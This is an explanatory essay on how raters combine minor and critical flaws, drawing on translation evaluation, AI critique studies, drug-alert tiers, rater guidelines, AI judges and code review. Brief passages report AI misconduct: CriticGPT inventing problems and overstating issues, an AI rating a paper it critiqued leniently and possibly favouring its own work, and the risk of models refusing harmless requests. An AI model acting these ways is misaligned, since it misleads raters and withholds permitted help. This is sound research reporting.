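*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested a version of ESA in which an AI marks the errors first. The system, GEMBA, used GPT-4 to highlight possible errors in a translation and label each one minor or major. Professional translators could then delete, move or relabel these marks and add their own. They then chose a score from 0 to 100 without seeing any score from the AI. Zouhar and colleagues preferred a system that flagged too many errors to one that flagged too few, because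 deleting a false mark is quicker than searching a whole translation for a missed error.

The translators worked on the same English-to-German translations that Kocmi and colleagues had used to test ESA without AI. The attention checks again replaced part of a translation with random words, which were deliberately left without AI marks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
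| Share of errors labeled major | 37% | 46% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Attention checks: score of undamaged version | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Attention checks: score of damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Attention checks: errors marked in damaged version | 1.86 | 4.48 |
| Attention checks: random words marked as an error | 56% | 71% |
| Attention checks: undamaged version scored higher | 86% | 76% |

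The annotators with AI marked more than three times as many errors as those without, but their average score was only 5.1 points lower. Under MQM's weights of 1 and 5, the penalty per segment would have risen from about 1.1 points to 4.6. The annotators without AI may have already lowered their scores for faults they noticed but didn't mark, and those with AI may have kept some marks they thought hardly mattered.

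The damaged translations show the same pattern more clearly. The annotators with AI marked two or three more errors in each one, yet both groups gave these translations an average score of 52.6. Once a translation contained obvious nonsense, the other errors seem to have had little effect on the score. The crime ratings were similar, in that a lesser harm affected the rating less when it appeared with a serious one.

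However, these comparisons are between bilingual speakers without AI and professional translators with it. The professionals whom Kocmi and colleagues tested without AI gave scores averaging almost 8 points higher than those from the translators with AI, so the AI's effect may be larger than the table suggests.

The translators changed the AI's severity labels in only about 12% of cases, raising the severity in 60% of these and lowering it in 40%. One translator, for example, lowered the severity of an error that turned the brand name "Mr. Coffee" into "Mr. Kaffee" in a German review. Changing a label took only a click, so effort can't explain why the changes were so rare. When different people had labeled overlapping errors independently, their labels matched only about half the time, so the translators probably accepted many labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

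The AI's severity labels also seem to have influenced the translators who edited its marks. The AI labeled 45% of the errors it flagged as major, and the translators' edited versions had 46%, compared with about a third for the professionals who worked without AI. Some of the difference may be because the AI found different errors.

The AI and the translators also defined major errors differently. GPT-4's instructions described them as errors that disrupt the flow and make the text hard or impossible to understand, while the translators' guidelines also counted serious changes of meaning. Taken literally, the AI's definition would make answer B's wrong notice period a minor flaw, because the sentence is easy to read. A rater who trusted that label would be applying a standard they hadn't been told to use.

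### Priming or real errors

Zouhar and colleagues suggest that priming may explain the lower scores, because the highlights drew the translators' attention to a translation's faults before they judged it as a whole. But the AI may instead have pointed out real errors that people working alone had missed. There were many errors to find, since annotators in the earlier WMT campaign had marked 3.37 per segment.

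The scores give some support to the second explanation. For individual segments, translators' scores with AI correlated at 0.29 with the earlier MQM scores, compared with about 0.24 for ESA scores without AI. If the highlights had only made people more critical in general, their scores shouldn't have matched an independent evaluation better.

The translators also didn't accept the marks blindly. When the AI had marked exactly one error in a segment, they deleted it 28% of the time. They made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they don't seem to have become careless. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before an attention check, but 73% in the document just after, when they had seen it miss a string of random words. One obvious miss therefore made them more skeptical of unrelated marks, although these figures measure only how many marks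 they kept, not how heavily they weighed them.

Other results fit both explanations. The correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 with AI, but seeing the same marks would push both scores in the same direction whether the marks were right or wrong. In the attention checks, the AI's marks seem to have helped people notice the nonsense but made their scoring of it less reliable. Annotators with AI marked the random words more often than those without it, but they gave the undamaged version the higher score less often.

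Translators may also search less carefully when the AI marks no errors. The AI marked nothing in about 24% of segments, and in 88% of those the translators added nothing either. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI missed little, but the translators may have overlooked errors as well, since a plausible mistranslation is much harder to notice than random words.

In a more direct test in 2022, Saunders and colleagues had OpenAI's contractors write critiques of summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from a model that they could copy, edit or ignore. Some of the summaries contained a serious flaw that another contractor had planted and tried to make hard to spot. Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, compared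 with 73% of those written without.

So the contractors were finding real flaws, and the model's suggestions didn't noticeably lower their standards. But because they wrote more critiques in total, they also wrote more invalid ones. The percentages imply that valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.2 to 0.4. A rater who adds up flaws would deduct points for both kinds.

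Most of the extra critiques were minor, but some were major or critical. The contractors assigned the severity labels themselves, so this experiment didn't test the effect of a label supplied by an AI. The model ranked its critiques by predicted helpfulness, and Saunders and colleagues suspected that this ranking favored nitpicks over severe flaws.

When contractors had help, the share of model-written summaries with at least one critique rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. If Saunders and colleagues kept their rule that any rating below 7 needs a critique, every summary without one got a 7, and the rest averaged about 4.4 without help and 4.3 with it. On this reading, nearly all of the drop came from contractors criticizing more summaries, not from harsher ratings of the summaries they criticized.

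That is still slightly surprising, because summaries that drew criticism only with the model's help presumably had milder flaws and so should have raised the average rating for criticized summaries. Perhaps a minor flaw lowers the rating more than it should once a contractor has written it down. Or the model may have exposed additional serious flaws in summaries the contractors would have criticized anyway, and the two effects canceled out.

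### Answers once rated flawless

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code. McAleese and colleagues also tried it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

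The comparison probably overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it reported problems in half of all answers, those problems would have lowered the ratings of about 12% of all answers. If it reported problems in a quarter of them, the figure would be 6%, the same as without a critique. Answers that a critic flags are also more likely to be faulty, so a second contractor would have rated some of them poorly anyway.

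Lower ratings don't prove better judgment, since CriticGPT sometimes made problems up. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques improved judgment using difficult programming problems, where they could run the code to find out which solutions worked. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by people improved contractors' comparisons of answers, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from chance.

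Both results come from much weaker models than those available in late 2026, and McAleese and colleagues expected stronger critics to do better. Still, critiques can lower the scores of two answers without helping a rater choose between them, especially if they identify a similar number of flaws in each.

### Longer critiques and more nitpicks

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. To measure this, they showed contractors four critiques of the same code at a time. The contractors answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

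- Did it point out a particular bug that the researchers already knew about?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it compared with the other critiques?

The scale for nitpicks ran from "no" through "I'm unsure" to "yes", so it measured how certain the contractor was that a critique contained nitpicks, not how many it contained. A critique with one nitpick and a critique with ten could both get a 7. Contractors also agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique mentioned the known bug, which isn't surprising, since raters often disagree about what counts as minor.

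To control the length of a critique, McAleese and colleagues used a search method they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

1. The critic has to start by quoting part of the answer. It writes four versions of a critique.
2. A reward model trained on contractors' ratings of critiques scores each version, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these with another quotation and comment, again in four versions. The search repeats the scoring and extending until it has completed four rounds.
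4. This produces 28 candidates, four from the first round and eight from each of the other three. The search picks the one with the highest total, which is the reward model's score plus a length modifier multiplied by the number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 2.0, while another quotes four and scores 1.4. Adding a length modifier of 0.2 per quoted passage brings the totals to 2.4 and 2.2, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.4, the totals are 2.8 and 3.0, so the longer one ranks higher. In the experiments, critiques averaged two to five quoted passages depending on the modifier, and four at the standard setting.

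The modifier gives the same bonus for quoting a trivial flaw as for quoting a severe one, so only the reward model's score can separate them. It should do so to some extent, because the contractors whose ratings trained it were told to prefer critiques without nitpicks.

McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between coverage and spurious claims would most improve raters' judgments. Finding out would have required separate training data for each setting, which was too expensive to collect. The answer also depends on how raters combine flaws. A longer critique that adds only trivial flaws could lower an answer's score, or raise it by diluting the serious flaws. The contractors' ratings of the critiques can't show which happens.

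When contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written, they often deleted some of its comments. The edited critiques contained fewer nitpicks and fake problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques that people wrote alone.

CriticGPT's comments carried no severity labels, but their wording could exaggerate a flaw. In one example, the code was supposed to open files only from a certain folder. CriticGPT correctly found that attackers could get around the check. It added that opening files in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities" and that all of the issues had to be fixed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated some of the issues. A rater who couldn't judge the code might have deducted as much for the read-only mode as for the faulty check.

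### Severity labels on drug alerts

An experiment could isolate the effect of a label by showing all raters the same answer and the same description of its flaw. For the lease summary, one group would read that the wrong notice period is a minor flaw, and another that it is a critical flaw. Comparing both with a third group that sees no label would show whether "minor" raises the score, "critical" lowers it, or both. No one appears to have published such an experiment on AI answers.

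The closest case comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns clinicians about drugs that interact badly. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) reviewed how clinicians had responded to these alerts. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, the study compared two hospitals, only one of which sorted its alerts into tiers by severity. Clinicians at that hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other.

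A gap that large is unlikely to come from the label alone. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to the two hospitals, so the staff and patients may have differed. Tiering can also change what an alert does. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that the software may have blocked the most dangerous prescriptions outright, in which case clinicians would have had to comply whatever the label.

Other evidence suggests that a severe label often has little effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with a study of electronic prescribing in which a high-severity rating raised acceptance of alerts only slightly. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021.

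Most of those overrides were probably reasonable, since pharmacists who reviewed some of them recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood thinners accounted for about half of all the alerts, and many alerts were false alarms because the software ignored details about the patient. If the label "very severe" is usually wrong, prescribers have good reason to stop treating it as important.

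Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts can lead clinicians to override important ones along with unimportant ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. But clinicians also override some warnings after taking them into account. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts, most commonly because they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Physicians who gave these reasons accepted the warning but judged that it didn't require a different drug. A rater might similarly accept that a flaw is real without letting it decide the verdict.

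Experts still favor sorting alerts into tiers by severity. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes tiers as one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but reports no clear consensus on how many to use. It also notes that the companies supplying the alerts have to judge severity for a generic patient. An AI that critiques a lease summary has the same problem if it doesn't know whether the tenant is about to move out.

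The comparison suggests that a "critical" label in an AI critique will influence raters only if they find it accurate. The translators' behavior supports this, since they were less likely to accept the AI's next marks after a single visible miss. But unlike a doctor, who usually knows enough to dismiss a bad alert, a rater may be using the critique because the answer is hard to judge.

### Displaying the AI's verdict

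Recent studies have varied other judgments that an AI shows to raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers had people check whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. They tested ten forms of AI assistance, which used different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, explanations, verdicts and confidence scores. The raters saw the cases in which the AI was least confident. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the combined judgment of several unassisted people.

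Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence scores. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. With practice, the raters improved enough that the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. The AI judged whether a sentence was true, not how serious an error was, but a severity label could plausibly have a similar effect. For answer B, it might be safer to show the rater the clause that requires three months' notice than to tell them the summary has a critical flaw.

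*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) came closer to changing the label on a fixed item. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analyzed the 26 altered scores that the videos themselves showed were wrong. Of these, 17 were too harsh and 9 were too generous.

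The experts rated how much they agreed with each of the AI's scores. Given one altered score and one correct score picked at random, these ratings would identify the altered one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In many cases, though, a wrong score seemed about as convincing as a right one. Even when a rater doubts the AI's score, it may still influence their own.

Where the AI's scores were unaltered, the experts' average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This probably overstates the AI's benefit, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read its comments. The experts were also rating the videos for a second time, and no comparison group rated them twice without the AI. Even so, the design could easily be adapted to study severity labels by altering a flaw's label instead of the score.

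Such an experiment would be worth running because AI reviewers can still exaggerate severity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists and an AI judged the significance of individual criticisms of scientific papers. For one paper, the AI called three similar concerns about replication "Significant", while the experts consistently called them "Marginally Significant". The AI gave nearly identical reasons each time, apparently because it carried its first judgment over to the later criticisms. To a rater, the three labels would still look like separate assessments.

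An AI can be harsh about single flaws and still be lenient overall. In the small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, the four people who worked from ChatGPT 5.1's critique all rated the paper just below or just above the conference's acceptance threshold. When the researchers had the AI rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, a clear acceptance. They suggest that it may have favored its own work. With one paper and four people, the gap could have other causes, but the people and the AI all worked from the same list of flaws.

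## Instructions that tell raters how to weigh flaws

Companies and researchers use written instructions to influence how raters weigh flaws, but they rarely state exactly how much worse one kind of flaw is than another. Most instructions give sample scores or rank some kinds of flaw above others, and leave raters to work out the rest.

### ESA's practice sentences

Kocmi and colleagues had their ESA annotators start with a short tutorial, and annotators couldn't continue until they had marked and scored every item as instructed. All but one of the items used a German sentence that means "The dog ran outside."

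| Translation | Error to mark | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside. | None | 100 | 0 |
| The dog walked outside. | "walked" (minor) | 80 | 20 |
| The dog stayed inside. | "stayed inside" (major) | 20 | 80 |
| The walked outside. | missing "dog" (major) | 5 | 95 |
| A stilted German sentence about a night outdoors | None | about 70 | about 30 |

In the tutorial, "stayed inside" lowers the score as much as four minor errors, and the missing dog lowers it nearly as much as five. Kocmi and colleagues later found a similar ratio, 4.8, in the annotators' scores, so the annotators may have partly learned it from the tutorial.

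The annotators clearly didn't copy the tutorial's deductions, though. Random words lowered the average score by only 27 points in the attention checks, and one annotator gave 86 to a translation that left out a speaker's label. The practice sentences are so short that one bad error destroys most of the meaning, whereas a real segment could be a whole paragraph. Annotators may have made all their deductions smaller for longer texts but kept the ratio, or arrived at a similar ratio on their own. To test this, half the annotators could be given a tutorial that deducts only 40 points for "stayed inside". If annotators learn the ratio from the tutorial, that group's ratio should fall toward two.

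The tutorial doesn't teach annotators how errors combine, because no item has them mark two. "The walked outside" contains two errors, since annotators have just learned to mark "walked" as minor, but the tutorial has them mark only the missing word "dog". Adding the deductions wouldn't always work, because two errors like "stayed inside" would take 160 points off a 100-point scale.

Annotators also see descriptions at four points on the slider. A translation at 33 keeps some of the meaning but leaves out significant parts. At 66, it keeps most of the meaning and may have some grammar mistakes or minor inconsistencies. These descriptions depend mainly on meaning, so small mistakes alone shouldn't bring a score far below 66.

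The slider descriptions and the tutorial can therefore rank the same answers in opposite orders. If a rater scored the lease summaries with the tutorial's deductions, A would lose 120 points for its six minor flaws and end at 0, while B would score 20 because its notice period is wrong. With the slider descriptions, A would score at least about 66 because everything it states is correct, and B would probably score lower.

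*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) gives a newer version of these instructions. Kocmi works at Cohere, an AI developer, and WMT used their Pearmut software for its 2026 campaign. The description at 66 is now "Middling", with minor issues of grammar or consistency, and no longer mentions meaning. The instructions also emphasize that better translations must get higher scores than worse ones. A rater who thinks C is worse than B would therefore have to score it lower, but could choose how much lower. Anyone who sets up a campaign in Pearmut can add tutorial items with required scores, so each campaign can teach raters its own way of weighing minor flaws against critical ones.

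Ten bilingual speakers tested the software on translations that an AI had written at three levels of quality. The best translations averaged 0.5 marked errors and a score of 95, the middle ones 3.4 errors and 69, and the worst 6.5 errors and 33. That is a loss of about 9 or 10 points per error at every level, as if the annotators were adding up the errors, although the instructions didn't tell them to. But these averages combine minor and major errors, so they don't show how many minor errors counted as much as one major error, and they could hide large differences between individual translations.

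### Putting truth before helpfulness

OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT ranked kinds of flaw instead of severities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes an excerpt. Labelers compared answers on whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could prefer a more helpful answer only if it met three conditions:

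- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task wasn't in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

This is a lexicographic order with an exception. In the lease example, most of A's flaws make A less helpful, since the instructions count clear language and avoiding rambling as part of helpfulness. B's wrong notice period makes B less truthful. If a lease summary counts as legal advice, the exception doesn't apply and A wins, no matter how many typos it has. In a film summary, a labeler might consider a wrong date only slightly untruthful and prefer the better-written answer.

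Labelers still had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant. If two answers were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or called a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but this doesn't show that they made these judgments the same way.

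Labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 7. The excerpt contains no rule for turning the yes-or-no responses into the overall rating.

While collecting the training data, OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness first, which was nearly the opposite priority. A labeler could therefore have preferred B during training and A in the final evaluation without changing their mind about either answer's flaws. OpenAI was looking for ways to train models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in some cases, particularly by refusing requests. But it noted that the risks differ between applications and that a model might learn to refuse harmless requests too. How heavily raters should weigh each kind of flaw therefore depends partly on what the model is for.

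For a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI had labelers compare continuations of a piece of text, some of it rude or violent. If all the continuations were plausible, labelers were to rank the less toxic one higher even if it was a little less plausible. The threshold for plausibility was confusing, because the instructions gave a continuity score of 2 as an example of a plausible continuation, but on their scale 1 meant "not at all plausible" and 4 meant "somewhat plausible".

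### When one finding forces the lowest rating

Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines, which are for judging web pages rather than AI answers, are an unusually detailed public example of a veto rule. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had about 16,000 raters in 2023, all employed by outside companies. The raters study the guidelines and take a test before they start. The current edition, from September 2025, is 182 pages long.

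Google (2025) instructs raters to grade a page's quality from Lowest to Highest. They first check whether the page has a harmful or deceptive purpose and whether it could cause harm. A page that fails either check gets the Lowest rating, whatever its other qualities. Raters then grade the remaining pages on how well they achieve their purpose.

Google tells raters to give a page the lowest rating if it contains even one piece of harmfully misleading information, such as a false election date. A wrong notice period on a page about tenants' rights might also count as harmfully misleading, since it could cost readers money. If raters applied this rule to the lease summaries, B and C would both get the lowest rating.

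Google also tells raters to disregard some flaws. They shouldn't judge a page harmfully misleading if its only errors are insignificant or concern a trivial topic, such as a celebrity's height. They also shouldn't conclude that a shop has a bad reputation because of one rude clerk or late package.

Several smaller errors can lead to the lowest rating, just as one significant error can. Google classes an informational page as untrustworthy if it has "multiple or significant factual inaccuracies" that would make users lose trust in it. Google doesn't specify how many smaller errors are enough, so the rater has to judge when users would stop trusting the page.

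Google says the lowest rating "is required" for some findings. For others, such as an extremely misleading title, it calls any one of them "justification" for that rating, which seems to leave raters more discretion. It also tells raters to judge controversial or distasteful pages by its standards instead of their personal opinions.

These rules change over time. Rijo reports that significant factual inaccuracies became a sign of an untrustworthy page only in the March 2024 edition. An unchanged page could therefore have received a lower rating after that date.

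### Telling an AI judge which details matter

Developers can also put weighing instructions in an AI judge's prompt. In *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025) wanted to stop judges from rejecting good answers over minor omissions, such as a missing release date in an answer about a software feature.

Xie and colleagues' prompt has the judge compare an answer with a model answer and sort the facts in the model answer into three groups. Critical facts directly address the question, supporting facts add useful context, and trivial facts are optional. The judge counts the missing facts in each group and gives a final score. Xie and colleagues call this explicit weighting, but the published procedure only tells the judge not to penalize missing trivial facts. It leaves the judge to decide how much more a critical fact counts than a supporting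 one. It also deals mainly with omissions, so it offers little help with a false statement like B's.

Xie and colleagues tested the prompt on 192 answers to questions about products from the software company Databricks. The original judge, a customized version of GPT-4o, had matched human judgments 85.9% of the time. Five models from 2023 and 2024 then judged the same answers with the new prompt and matched human judgments 88.5% to 95.8% of the time, an average gain of 6.4 percentage points. The standard GPT-4o matched human judgments on 16 more answers than the original judge, and GPT-4o mini on 5 more.

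The gain may not come from the weighting, because Xie and colleagues changed the judge along with the prompt and didn't report how the five models did with the old prompt. If most of the original judge's mistakes were unfair rejections, any instruction to be more lenient might also have helped. *JudgeProfile* offers better evidence that weighting can help, but its researchers applied the fitted weights themselves instead of asking the judge to do it.

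### Asking for errors before a score

In *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025), the judges are five models that work much like ESA annotators. Each model lists the errors in a text that affect one quality, such as conciseness, and rates their severity from 1 to 5. It then gives an overall score from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent", and the system averages the five scores. A judge has to identify at least one error to justify any score below the maximum, as OpenAI's contractors had to in the study by Saunders and colleagues. Beyond that, the judge decides how the severities affect the score.

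On a test of whether news summaries were factually consistent with their sources, the five models' averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human judgments. Individually, the models ranged from 0.61 to 0.66. GPT-4 reached 0.64 when asked for a score directly, so the advantage over it seems to come largely from averaging. Kartáč and colleagues didn't test the same models without the list of errors, so the effect of listing errors first is unknown.

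Removing the prompt's rules lowered the correlation by up to 5.6 percentage points. But those rules also told the judges to consider only the quality in question and not to make extra assumptions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the weighing instructions alone. Switching the ratings between words and numbers made little difference to the averaged scores, although it affected some individual models a lot.

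Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested whether the severity ratings affect the score at all. They took error lists from three of the same models, changed the severity ratings but not the text or the error descriptions, and had each model score the text again. This is close to the experiment that seems to be missing for human raters.

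Raising every severity rating by two points changed the overall score in only 21% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the type of text. Even adding an error of maximum severity, which supposedly ruined the whole text, changed it in only 19% to 71%. Some of the unchanged scores were already at the minimum, and on a five-point scale a judge might react to an error without changing the score by a full point. Still, these judges weren't using a fixed formula or a strict veto.

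Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to the wording of an error than to its severity number. The share of scores that changed supports this only when they made errors milder by two points, where rewording the explanation changed more scores than lowering the number in seven of nine comparisons. Changing the number changed more scores in seven of nine comparisons when they made errors more severe.

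All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow severity ratings more closely. But a developer who wants a critical flaw to count as much as a particular number of minor ones can't assume that a judge will weigh them that way just because its prompt asks it to rate severity.

### Fixed rules or the rater's judgment

The main argument for a fixed rule is consistency. With a formula, two raters who label the same flaws the same way must give the same score. Written rules also let an organization correct a misunderstanding for everyone at once. Google says it revises its guidelines when raters find a concept especially challenging, and its October 2021 update clarified what counts as lowest-quality content.

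A formula may not make scores much more consistent, because raters find and label different flaws. Kocmi and colleagues had the same annotators repeat their work two months later using two methods, ESA and MQM. Neither was very repeatable, and MQM, which uses a formula, had no clear advantage. The linear correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM, while the rank correlation was 0.15 for ESA and 0.21 for MQM.

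A fixed rule may also match people's judgments less well. ESA annotators' own scores matched the earlier MQM evaluation better than scores calculated from the errors they had marked. Terentowicz and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff for TIGERScore, an AI judge that adds up penalties for each error. Its score always reflects its list of errors, but it correlates less well with human judgments than the scores that other judges assign directly.

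TIGERScore's poor results may be due to the errors it missed rather than its formula, since no formula can account for errors that the judge doesn't find. Kartáč and colleagues had experts check the errors that TIGERScore and their own five-model system marked in 40 basketball reports. The experts confirmed 21 of the passages that TIGERScore had marked and 303 of those marked by the five-model system.

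A stronger objection to fixed rules is that the same mistake can matter in one context and not in another. A wrong number is trivial in a celebrity's height but serious in an election date. OpenAI's exception for high-stakes domains and Google's for insignificant errors both deal with this, but each requires the rater to make another judgment.

That judgment can lead raters to argue about the label instead of the score. The distinction between labels can be fine. Under Google's rules for copied content, the lowest rating is appropriate if a page shows "little to no" effort, originality or added value, and the next rating up, Low, is appropriate if these are merely low. Two raters who disagree about the page's quality could both follow the rule by describing the effort differently. Under a veto, a rater who thinks answer B deserves to lose can get that result by calling the wrong notice period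 critical.

Giving raters worked examples of the most important distinctions could reduce this problem. A company could specify that a wrong deadline is critical when the user needs to act on it, and show how to score an answer with a wrong deadline and several typos. ESA's tutorial already uses examples with required scores, but none has several errors, which is when raters most need to know how much each error should count.

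## Code review: nits, blocking comments and approval

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code, comments on particular lines, and then approves the change or holds it back. Many reviewers start an unimportant comment with "Nit:" to tell the author that approval doesn't depend on it. On GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, programmers call a proposed change a pull request and call accepting it merging.

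### How a review ends in a verdict

*Google's Code Review Guidelines (GitHub Adaptation)* (Solmaz, 2025) slightly rewords Google's published guidelines for GitHub users. The main rule is that reviewers should favor approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it isn't perfect. Demanding perfection holds up useful improvements and discourages people from making more. Reviewers can still mention anything that could be better, but they should put "Nit:" before unimportant points so the author can choose to ignore them. They also shouldn't block a change over a personal style preference.

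In *Critique*, Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs describe the review tool of that name, the most popular one at Google. An author can add a change to the shared code when it meets three conditions:

- At least one reviewer has marked it "looks good to me" (LGTM).
- The gatekeepers for that part of the code have approved it.
- No comment is still unresolved.

Comments start as unresolved, and the author has to address them. But a reviewer can post an optional comment as already resolved, so the author doesn't have to address it. The author can also resolve a comment by replying to it, without changing any code. Sadowski and colleagues therefore call unresolved comments a soft requirement, whereas only a reviewer can give an LGTM or an approval.

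Google dropped the "Needs More Work" and "LGTM++" ratings from Critique. A reviewer who objects to a change now withholds the LGTM and has to tie the objection to something specific that the author can fix. Raters who score an AI's answer from 1 to 7 can give a 3 based only on a general impression.

Reviewers can also approve a change while their comments are outstanding. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* recommends this in certain situations, especially when the author is in another time zone and would otherwise wait a day for the LGTM. In Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, *Minimizing Review Lag Across Time Zones* advises reviewers to consider writing "LGTM with nits" if only minor issues remain, and not to require a second round for trivial changes.

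### Blocking and non-blocking comments

"Nit" doesn't have a single meaning, even at Google. Google's *How to write code review comments* defines a nit as a minor thing that the author technically should do, and it has separate labels, "Optional" and "FYI", for suggestions and background information. In the guidelines that Solmaz adapted, the author can ignore a nit, and reviewers can also use the label for purely educational comments. A nit may therefore be a small flaw, a matter of taste, or a tip about code that has nothing wrong with it.

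Conventional Comments, a public standard for writing review comments, separates these cases. Each comment starts with a label, and the reviewer can add a marker in parentheses for whether it blocks acceptance. Four of the labels are relevant here:

- **nitpick**: a trivial request based on preference, which never blocks
- **issue**: a specific problem
- **todo**: a small, trivial but necessary change
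- **chore**: a simple task that the author must finish before acceptance

The standard separates the size of a flaw from its effect on the verdict, which severity labels such as minor and major don't do. In one of its examples, a reviewer marks a real problem, buttons of the wrong color, as "issue (ux,non-blocking)" because the author can fix it in a follow-up. But the optional "typo" label works like "todo", so even a spelling mistake is a necessary change.

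The markers are useful because some organizations treat every comment as blocking unless the reviewer marks it otherwise, and others do the opposite. Reviewers use a third marker, "if-minor", to ask the author to make a change only if it turns out to be small.

Some projects have comments that don't affect the verdict but still need attention. Carbon's *Code review*, which sets rules for a programming language project, lets a team accept a proposal while noting trivial wording changes that the author has to settle before merging. *Banish the word "nitpick" from code reviews* (2024) suggests finer categories, such as changes the author must make in a follow-up and changes that can wait until later in the project. It argues that authors should never have to guess, and that GitHub's interface makes explicit only the reviewer's verdict on the whole pull request.

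### The lease summaries as pull requests

These conventions imply a simple combining rule:

approve if the number of blocking comments is 0, and otherwise don't

Code review follows a veto rule in which one blocking comment stops approval and nits (minor flaws) don't count, however many there are.

Suppose a reviewer treats the wrong notice period as blocking and the six small flaws as nits. The reviewer approves answer A with six nits and sends B and C back for changes, and C's extra flaws make no difference. A therefore beats B, although it narrowly lost to B under MQM's weights of 1 and 5. But A also ties with a flawless summary, because both are approved.

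The result could change if some of A's flaws aren't nits. Google treats its style guide as the final authority on style, so if the guide required one date format, the odd date would be more than a matter of taste. Under Conventional Comments, the author would have to correct the typo too. Approval of A might then be delayed briefly while the date and typo were fixed.

This rule suits code better than AI answers because the author can revise code after the review, whereas a rater normally judges an answer as the user would receive it. B has no flaws left after one correction, while A might be merged with all six of its flaws. A code reviewer also compares a change with the existing code and only has to decide whether to approve it. A rater often has to choose between two answers that are both good enough to approve, and the nits may be the only difference between them.

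Google's guidelines don't fully support giving nits zero weight. They warn that code often gets worse through many small declines, and that most systems become complex through small changes that add up. Since a change has to improve the code overall, a reviewer could reject a change with enough trivial flaws even if none of them was blocking. The guidelines don't specify how many would be enough.

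### How AI reviewers label flaws

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can give each flaw a priority from 0 to 3 and then judge the whole change as "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) includes the prompt and the output format. The prompt tells Codex to prioritize severe issues and avoid nits unless they block understanding of the change. Documentation hosted by Mintlify, a documentation company, describes the priorities as follows:

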